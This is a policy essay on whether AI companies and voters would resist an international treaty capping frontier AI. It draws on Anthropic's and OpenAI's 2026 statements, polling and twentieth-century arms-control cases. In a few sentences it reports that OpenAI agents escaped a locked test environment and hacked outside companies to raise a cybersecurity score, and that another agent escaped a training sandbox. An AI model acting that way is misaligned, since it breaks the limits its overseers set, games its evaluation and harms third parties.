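A Chinese company could not openly campaign against a treaty that the Communist Party leadership had decided to join. It depends on the state for licences and often for finance, and the state can punish it severely. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before.

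Companies can still influence the details. Their experts help write technical standards, and some of their founders sit on national advisory bodies. In April 2023, China published draft rules for generative AI that would have required providers to ensure that all generated content was true and accurate. The final version, in July, relaxed this demand and dropped a blanket licensing requirement, though it kept security assessments and strict political controls on content. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign competitors. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the change came from company pressure and how much from the government's wish to lead in AI, because officials make these decisions in private.

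Company opposition can also reach China's central government through local governments. Local officials win promotion partly by delivering economic growth, so they have a reason to protect a successful AI company in their city. In the 2010s, some local officials protected their factories from air pollution rules by under-reporting emissions and interfering with monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors.

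In the United States, company opposition would probably appear before ratification, in public hearings and a Senate vote. In China, it would be more likely to appear after ratification, as lax enforcement by officials who had never openly objected to the treaty. Other governments would find that harder to detect, and American companies could cite even a suspicion of it as a reason for the United States not to ratify.

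## How careful companies and voters respond when others stay out

The third step in MIRI's argument is that reluctance to join an agreement spreads from reckless companies to careful ones. Part of this claim can be checked against public statements that several AI companies made in 2026 about what they would do alone and what they would do only if others did the same.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

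Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, until Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

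Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others went ahead with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise in advance. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

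Rivals were only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also said that the capability levels meant to trigger new safeguards had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The company also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". These problems would have made the pledge hard to keep even without competitors.

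The new policy kept three promises that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
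| A competitor has much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A close race against at least one careless competitor is missing from this list, and that is the case MIRI worries about. The policy also makes no distinction between competitors at home and abroad. One careless developer anywhere, if its models are good enough, would suspend the second promise. (The table follows version 3.0. Anthropic had issued version 3.3 by the end of May.)

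Restraint has spread between companies too. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish something of the kind. Anthropic introduced its stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 without waiting for other companies, and considers the burden reasonable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei says he asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data fits the same pattern. Companies copy each other's restraint while it requires little sacrifice, but worry about their competitors when it requires more.

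### The employees' letter and OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the full text and counts 1,224 signatures by the following day. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

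The letter's signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want guidance backed by the government, which could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

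Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but the signers describe something closer to a stag hunt, since they imply that they would slow down if they were sure the others would too. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down."

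The letter is better evidence of what some employees think than of what their companies think. Andrew Trask calculated, in figures quoted by thezvi, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI operations. Musk's xAI was notably absent. The signers also want different things. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI, while another thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it played down the danger.

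OpenAI has slowed its AI training on its own. After the July incident, it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI says it again paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses show that a company can hold back alone for a while despite competition, but not that it would do so for years. OpenAI still launched a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, around the beginning of September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that the company was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can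 use the freed chips to serve paying customers. At about the same time, Sam Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

### What Amodei and Altman proposed

Amodei called for slower progress in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, divides his plan into three steps according to who has to take part:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this alone, and asked governments to require it of others.
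2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They need government support for this, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with verification.

Anthropic's unilateral step slows the company only a little. It could still make the later steps easier, since in some theoretical models companies hold back more readily when they can see what their rivals are doing. The second step is more revealing because it would bind American companies while China remained outside. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. So he accepts some restraint even if foreign rivals aren't bound, but only as much as the American lead allows.

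He put a rough figure on that restraint in the second essay, published on 30 November. It outlines a federal law with five elements, including testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. It proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. If Chinese companies did not wait as well, a single delay could use up between two-thirds and nearly all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. The comparison is crude, since Raschka measured public models and the wait would apply inside companies, but it suggests that a law could not require many such delays before its supporters' own condition failed.

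Amodei considers a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted such an agreement would last. His objection to a halt therefore depends heavily on what he expects foreign governments to do.

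OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, came out on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

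OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. But Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is also unclear whether a Chinese refusal would release American companies from the rules, a question that Amodei's plan does answer. Agreement may be hard to get even among companies at home. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon discover how difficult it is to persuade every frontier developer.

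### The critics, and the companies' answers

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. There are plenty of historical reasons for this suspicion. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company equally leaves the leader in front. Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite such accusations, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

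Other critics think Anthropic restrains itself too little. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In his second essay, twelve days after the statement, Amodei addresses the general charge by saying that a "race to the top" means setting an example that others copy, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

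The February decision may also have damaged trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers considered it a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he writes. When a company withdraws a promise because it distrusts its rivals, they have a reason to distrust it too, and reluctance to commit can then spread even if nobody's profits have changed.

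Chinese officials have reasons to distrust the American plans. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which Xi wants loosened, so a Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as an invitation to slow down while the United States keeps its lead. China may still take the danger seriously. In November, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China may therefore be more open to a bargain than American companies assume, but less open to Amodei's terms.

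### Refusing to go first, or refusing to sign

In MIRI's account, fear of rivals who aren't bound by an agreement discourages careful companies from restraining themselves. In another account, the same fear leads them to ask for a rule that covers everyone. Anthropic's February decision seems to fit MIRI's account and the July letter seems to fit the other, but either account could explain both actions.

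A company that refuses to stop first and calls for a common rule may not want one, as the earlier example of two companies and a forbidden new model shows. When training the model costs 50, each company refuses to stop first but sincerely wants a common rule. If training costs 20 instead, each company earns 52 from the race and still only 32 under a shared cap, so it prefers the race. It would also refuse to stop first, and it could call for a common rule just as loudly if it expected none to be adopted.

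How far reluctance spreads depends on how many others must take part before each company will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such chain reactions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a group of ten companies, for example, the first might support an agreement whatever the others do, while the second needs one other supporter, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, which needs nine. The first company's support would bring in the second, those two would bring in the third, and eventually all ten would support it.

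Now suppose that the fourth company, which needed three others, will never support the agreement. The first three still do, but the fifth needs four supporters and there are only three, so it stays out. So do the five companies after it, which need even more. One refusal has reduced the number of supporters from ten to three. If the tenth company had refused instead, the other nine would still have joined. If every company needed all nine others, a refusal by any one of them would leave the agreement with no supporters.

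Anthropic's second promise is of this last, most fragile type because it requires evidence about all competitors. Amodei's proposed law is less fragile because it depends only on American companies, although it also requires much less of them. A treaty between the United States and China with a few weak holdouts would fall between these cases. None of the companies has said whether it would accept a compute cap on those terms.

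Several kinds of behaviour would help to separate the two accounts:

- **Naming the condition in advance.** A company that wants assurance can say which rivals have to join, what proof it would accept, and what limit it would then obey. A company using rivals as an excuse would keep the condition vague, or add another one whenever somebody met the last.
- **Asking for a conditional start.** A treaty can take effect only once certain countries have ratified it. A company that fears being bound alone should welcome such a clause, while one that dislikes the limit itself would go on opposing the treaty.
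- **Matching a rival's restraint.** When a competitor verifiably slows down, a company waiting for assurance should slow down too. One that wants to win would speed up.

The first test has given mixed results so far. Anthropic's policy states its conditions more clearly than OpenAI's proposal does, but leaves the company to judge whether anyone has met them. The third test has barely begun. OpenAI's September pause gave rivals a chance to slow down too, and Amodei's plan from that month expressly avoids halting training. But Anthropic could not easily have verified the pause or known how long it would last, so its failure to match it is weak evidence of what it would do under a treaty with inspections. There is good evidence that careful companies hesitate to act alone, but much weaker evidence that they would oppose signing an agreement alongside most of their rivals, which is the claim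 MIRI's third link depends on.

Governments will settle the matter if companies cannot, and elected ones have to consider whether voters would punish them for signing an agreement while others stay out.

### What polls have found

Large majorities in Western polls want AI developers to be cautious. In late September and early October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes people who would lift a ban once scientists had solved the safety problem, so support for a permanent ban is lower.

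In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60 per cent supported a law against developing AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors wanted this result, and neither question mentioned what people would give up or whether China would accept the same rule.

A spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults comes closer to the real choice. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But 79 per cent also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must hold both views. These people may see no conflict until somebody tells them that a treaty would force them to choose, and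 opponents of a treaty have a strong incentive to do that.

Attitudes to AI have since become a political issue. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the view that voters in November's elections sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders have called for legislation. This does not guarantee support for Amodei's version, which had a chilly reception outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). A treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, and securing them would take much more than public unhappiness about AI.

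### International rules in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment. They showed people pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, to see which features made people choose one over the other. This is hard to learn from a poll question, which usually describes only one policy.

The study surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level.

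People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it put safety ahead of innovation, but only 3 points more likely when its rules were international instead of national. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others.

Preferences varied around this average. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This matters for a treaty because the United States and China would have to lead MIRI's coalition. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers are protecting their countries' competitive positions, as people sometimes do over trade and the environment.

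The lack of preference among Americans may mean that they would accept either arrangement, not that they reject a treaty, since even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. More importantly, the proposals did not say which countries would join, so one respondent may have imagined rules covering the whole world and another a club of allies without China. The study cannot show how many would change their minds if a major rival refused to join. To measure that, researchers would have to tell some respondents that China had signed and others that it had not, and keep the rest of the treaty the same.

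### What climate experiments suggest

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran an experiment of this type on climate policy in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013). They surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary treaties that differed in cost, how countries would share that cost, monitoring and penalties, and how many countries took part.

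Participation mattered in all four countries. People were more than ten percentage points more likely to choose a treaty with 160 of the world's 192 countries than one with 20. The cost to their own household mattered even more. On its face, the effect of participation supports the idea that public support falls when other countries stay out.

But someone who picks the wider of two treaties may still prefer the narrow one to no treaty. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked more directly about the response to other countries' behaviour in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), which covers the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use if and only if other countries did so. People were more willing to punish polluting countries with economic sanctions and public criticism, especially when those countries were breaking a treaty.

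In their 2017 review *How Strong Is Public Support for Unilateral Climate Policy and What Drives It?*, Liam McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that support for such policy depends mainly on people's own values and what the policy would cost them, and much less on what other countries do. In 2019 they published experiments in the United States and China, the two largest emitters. Learning that other countries were failing to keep their promises under the Paris Agreement did little to reduce people's support for it.

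These results can be reconciled. People like wide participation when they design a treaty, because a wider treaty is fairer and achieves more. When asked whether their own country should act, most seem to decide on other grounds. However, Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found in 2022 that support for costly climate policies did rise if other countries adopted them too. Taken together, the evidence suggests that a climate policy loses some support when other countries stay out, but usually not enough to turn a supportive public against it.

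### Why AI may be different

Voters have better reasons to care about holdouts from a treaty on superintelligence than from a climate treaty, because one holdout does far more damage. Suppose a voter thinks a universal halt would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, but that one capable holdout would leave it at 8 per cent. The treaty would then lose three-quarters of its benefit. A voter who understands this should care far more about participation than the people in the climate studies did.

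A country that alone keeps developing AI might gain a great deal of power over its neighbours, while one that burns more coal gains little. A holdout from an AI agreement could therefore make voters feel less safe as well as unfairly treated. Gallup's 79 per cent figure suggests that many Americans would listen to a warning about that danger.

Cost, however, should reduce support for a compute cap less than for a climate treaty. Household cost had the largest effect in Bechtel and Scheve's experiment, and a climate treaty raises bills that people already pay. A compute cap would mostly take away products that nobody has used yet, which voters would rarely miss. They might notice, though, if falling AI shares reduced their pensions. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

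Survey experiments also measure how people react to a sentence or two in private. In a real ratification debate, voters would hear the argument about outsiders for months, from companies with far more money than the groups that fought Kyoto. Voters have had decades to form opinions about climate change but only a few years to think about advanced AI, so a campaign might shift their views more. Their views could shift either way, because an accident like the one OpenAI disclosed in July would give the treaty's supporters an argument too.

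## What happened when arms control treaties met private industry

No government has yet asked AI companies to give up a product under a treaty, but governments have made similar demands of other industries. In the twentieth century, shipbuilders, reactor makers, chemical companies and drug companies all stood to lose from arms control. How hard they fought a treaty depended largely on whether they sold what it would limit and on what inspectors might see.

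### Shipbuilders and the Geneva conference of 1927

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. They also limited the size of cruisers, which were smaller and faster, but not their number. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva in 1927 to close this gap. France and Italy declined to join, leaving the other three countries to negotiate.

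Three American shipbuilding companies stood to gain if the talks failed. After a long Senate investigation of the arms industry, the Nye Committee found in its *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) that the navy had given them $53,744,000 of work a few months before the conference. The committee also listed builders' profits of 21.8 to 36.9 per cent on six cruisers of the period. At those rates, the companies could expect to make roughly $10 million to $14 million from the work.

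In March 1927, executives of the companies hired William Shearer, a publicist who campaigned for a bigger navy, to attend the conference. The president of Bethlehem Steel later said the fee was $25,000, of which his company paid a third. He insisted that they had hired Shearer only as an observer, in a letter that the White House published after Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929). Companies with this much at stake can justify hiring a lobbyist who will probably achieve nothing. If a successful conference would have cancelled all the work, Shearer needed to raise the chance of failure by only a quarter of a percentage point to be worth his fee. If it would have cancelled a tenth of the work, he needed to raise that chance by 2.5 points.

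In Geneva, Shearer circulated daily attacks on the British position and gave reporters tables of gun sizes and tonnages. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, reports that Shearer took his information from a booklet by the American navy's senior advisory board. In 1929 he sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay and said he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference, according to Time's *National Affairs*. After the lawsuit exposed the arrangement, President Herbert Hoover condemned the companies' secret propaganda, and the Senate opened an inquiry.

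Shearer probably did not change the outcome. Fanning concludes that he "made little real difference" to the negotiations, and notes that he missed the conference's biggest leak, which went to French journalists. The governments already disagreed sharply. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the Americans wanted a lower limit on total tonnage and the freedom to build large ships within it. One American admiral said his country could "quite well afford to break up the conference" if the alternative was to sacrifice national interests. Coolidge told his delegation to state its position clearly and "let blame fall where may."

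However, Drew Pearson, a reporter who had covered the conference, told the Senate inquiry that Shearer appeared to be a real influence against goodwill between Britain and America, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). Shearer himself is a poor witness. The newspaper report *Naval Propagandist* records that he boasted of wrecking the talks when he was seeking more pay, but told senators who questioned him that he did not claim to have done so.

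The conferences before and after are a better test, because shipbuilders stood to lose from those too, yet governments reached agreement at both. They did so in Washington in 1922, and in London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers as well. The Senate approved the London treaty by 58 votes to 9. Fanning describes Hoover and the new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, as keener on disarmament than their predecessors. The comparison is imperfect because by 1930 the Shearer scandal had made it awkward for shipbuilders to object in public.

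The shipbuilders may have had more influence on what followed Geneva. The Nye Committee found that Shearer promoted fears of war with England in 1928 and 1929 while still on their payroll. The navy asked Congress for 71 new ships but cut its request to 16 after peace groups campaigned against the bill, and Congress approved those in 1929. One congressman said he would have voted against new ships if the conference had succeeded. Another said that if other nations rejected American views, the United States was "practically forced to keep up with whatever programs they may set up." The failed talks gave supporters of a bigger navy the same argument about keeping up with rivals that AI companies now use against regulation.

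The governments planned for outsiders by reserving a right to respond. During the Geneva talks, the US government was willing to accept an escape clause that would apply if countries outside the treaty built more warships. The London treaty included such a clause because France and Italy had not accepted its cruiser limits. The clause reassured the parties that they could respond if a non-party threatened to overtake them, but it put no pressure on outsiders to join.

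### Reactor makers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many private companies sold reactors and equipment that could help a government make nuclear weapons, though none sold the weapons themselves. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, but committed them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, they expected easier access to nuclear power.

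Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that these inspections gave an international body unprecedented control, and that governments accepted them because they strongly believed in the danger. President Kennedy, for example, reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had carried at least a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

West German industry still objected in 1967, while the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the treaty. Companies feared that foreign inspectors would learn their reactor designs and pass them to competitors. They also complained that inspectors would visit them but not their American, British or Soviet rivals. Conservative politicians took up these complaints and added their own worries about national status. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, compared the treaty to a Versailles "of cosmic dimensions".

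Negotiators met many of the objections without giving up inspections. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. Engineers at the West German research centre in Karlsruhe helped develop a system that tracks nuclear material at a few agreed points in each plant, using instruments where possible, so that inspectors need to see less of the rest of the plant. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in May 1975. The concessions to industry were one reason. Another was that Willy Brandt, who had become chancellor a month before the signing, wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc.

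Eight weeks after ratifying the treaty, West Germany agreed to sell up to eight reactors to Brazil, which had not joined it. The deal also included plants for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used fuel, either of which can produce material for bombs. The American company Westinghouse had sold Brazil its first reactor, but the US government would not let American companies export enrichment or separation plants, so they could not match the West German offer.

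The American companies and the competitors that undercut them both came from countries that had joined the treaty. The treaty required inspections of the exported plants but did not forbid their sale, so the American companies lost business because of their own government's stricter policy. Meanwhile, France, which had not yet joined, agreed to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

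India had already alarmed the exporting countries in May 1974 by testing a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975, seven exporters began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to require inspections for a list of exports and to show restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. France took part, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. West Germany and France soon stopped offering new plutonium-separation plants, and the South Korean and Pakistani sales fell through under American pressure. Brazil has completed only one of the eight reactors it planned to build with West German help.

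The exporters had found it easier to give up a sale when their competitors gave it up too, but they did not generally require buyers to open all their nuclear activities to inspection until 1992. By then, the treaty had been in force for 22 years, and some countries had bought reactors without joining it. In 2008 the group exempted India, which still had not joined the treaty, at the urging of the United States. American business groups that hoped for reactor sales had lobbied for the exemption.

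Companies had less to do with the treaty's best-known failures. North Korea joined in 1985 in return for a Soviet promise of reactors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has not disarmed. Iran joined in 1970 and later built a secret enrichment plant, which an opposition group revealed in 2002. Iran was still a party to the treaty in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

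Governments ran both programmes for reasons other than profit, but private suppliers made money from them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to both countries through a network of businesses, some of them in countries that had joined the treaty. A government's decision to join therefore did not guarantee that every company on its territory would obey the treaty.

### Chemical makers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

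The American chemical industry helped defeat a much weaker agreement than the one it later supported. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production. The Senate shelved it in 1926 after the industry, veterans' groups and the army's Chemical Warfare Service campaigned against it.

Governments negotiated a convention on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925. The Nye Committee (1936) found that representatives of du Pont, which sold military powder, had raised objections with American officials beforehand, and that the American delegation then weakened the draft in two important ways. The committee said it had "no record of any munitions company aiding any proposals for limitation of armaments."

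By the 1990s the industry had changed sides. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that deals with companies under the treaty, companies may still produce toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. American companies were not selling nerve gas, and Congress had voted in 1985 to end military production of chemical weapons.

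The board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association urged the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, arguing in a letter that the treaty required other nations "to do what the United States is already doing." An executive vice-president of DuPont, which had objected to arms control in 1925, was among the signers. The letter appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing on 15 April 1997.

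Industry representatives had also helped design and test the inspections and reporting forms. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists by how directly someone could use them to make weapons. Senator Joe Biden told the hearing that the rules for the most dangerous list would apply to 11 American facilities, the rules for the middle list to fewer than 35, and the rules for the list of widely used industrial chemicals to about 100. As many as 1,800 other companies would only have to report roughly how much they produced. A Commerce Department official expected about 40 routine inspections a year.

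Exporters had more to lose if the United States stayed out. The treaty requires its parties to restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-parties, a rule that Biden said American negotiators had insisted on. A government fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the association's estimate that these restrictions would put $600 million of sales a year at risk, about 1 per cent of the roughly $60 billion of chemicals that the United States exported annually. The White House's *Industry, business support CWC* gives a similar figure for imports and exports combined, so the loss of exports may have been smaller.

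This support was unexpected. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an industry leader who said senators acted surprised whenever he came to argue for the treaty.

Some smaller companies opposed the treaty. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, said the association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that large companies cope more easily with regulation, which keeps smaller competitors out of the market. Rumsfeld's argument is a good reason not to treat a large company's support for regulation as a sacrifice. The argument was weaker here because most of the smaller companies would only have to fill in a two- or three-page form. A trade association of 260 mostly small chemical companies also supported ratification.

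The Senate had planned to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996 but called off the vote. Pell (1996), in *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention*, told fellow senators that some of the recent criticism came from a simple desire to kill the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so the treaty would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted against it.

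Industry support was one of several reasons the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* credits the backing of two senior Republicans, George Bush and Bob Dole, and President Clinton's promise to withdraw if the spread of chemical weapons threatened American security. But the companies' support made it harder for opponents to present the treaty as a threat to American business. Nearly every country has since joined, although Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

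### Drug makers and the biological weapons protocol

American drug companies supported the chemical treaty too. *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter in which the president of their trade association called on the Senate to ratify it. In the same years, the association resisted routine inspections under a separate agreement on biological weapons.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol that would let countries check on one another. Each country would declare its relevant laboratories and factories, accept short visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

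Drug companies feared losing their trade secrets, though they would not have had to stop selling anything. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a competitor who obtained a few cells could grow more. An inspector might also learn about a process by looking at the equipment. Companies also worried that a false accusation could ruin their reputations. The American drug industry's association was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions under strict safeguards, but not routine visits.

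In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said the draft would "put national security and confidential business information at risk." Ryan (2026) writes in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the United States had abandoned a decade of work.

The industry's objection was therefore part of the government's official explanation, whereas Coolidge's delegation in 1927 had military reasons of its own. But American officials doubted that the visits would catch anyone, because a laboratory can use much the same equipment for vaccines and weapons and can remove the evidence quickly. They also wanted to protect secret research on defences against biological attack. The New York Times revealed in September 2001 that this research had included building and testing a model of a Soviet germ bomb. European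 governments supported the draft even though their own large drug companies had secrets to protect, so fear for trade secrets does not fully explain the American refusal.

Rejecting the protocol also carried no commercial penalty. The United States already belonged to the 1972 convention, which has no trade restrictions like those that threatened chemical exporters.

### The four cases beside an AI agreement

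MIRI's draft treaty would intrude on companies more than any of these agreements. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. The coalition would also enforce its ban on certain research, partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.

| | Cruiser limits, 1927 | Nuclear treaty, 1968 | Chemical treaty, 1993 | Biological protocol, 2001 | MIRI's AI treaty |
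|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the technology | Private and navy shipyards | States owned the weapons; state and private companies sold reactors | States owned the weapons; private companies made the chemicals | Mostly private companies, with some state laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| Revenue at stake for industry | $53.7 million of orders for three companies | Some exports, mainly of sensitive plants | Almost none from joining; about 1% of US chemical exports from staying out | No direct loss of sales, but valuable trade secrets | Much of what companies hope to earn from future models |
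| Is the banned thing a main product? | Yes, for the shipyards | No | No | No | Yes, the next model |
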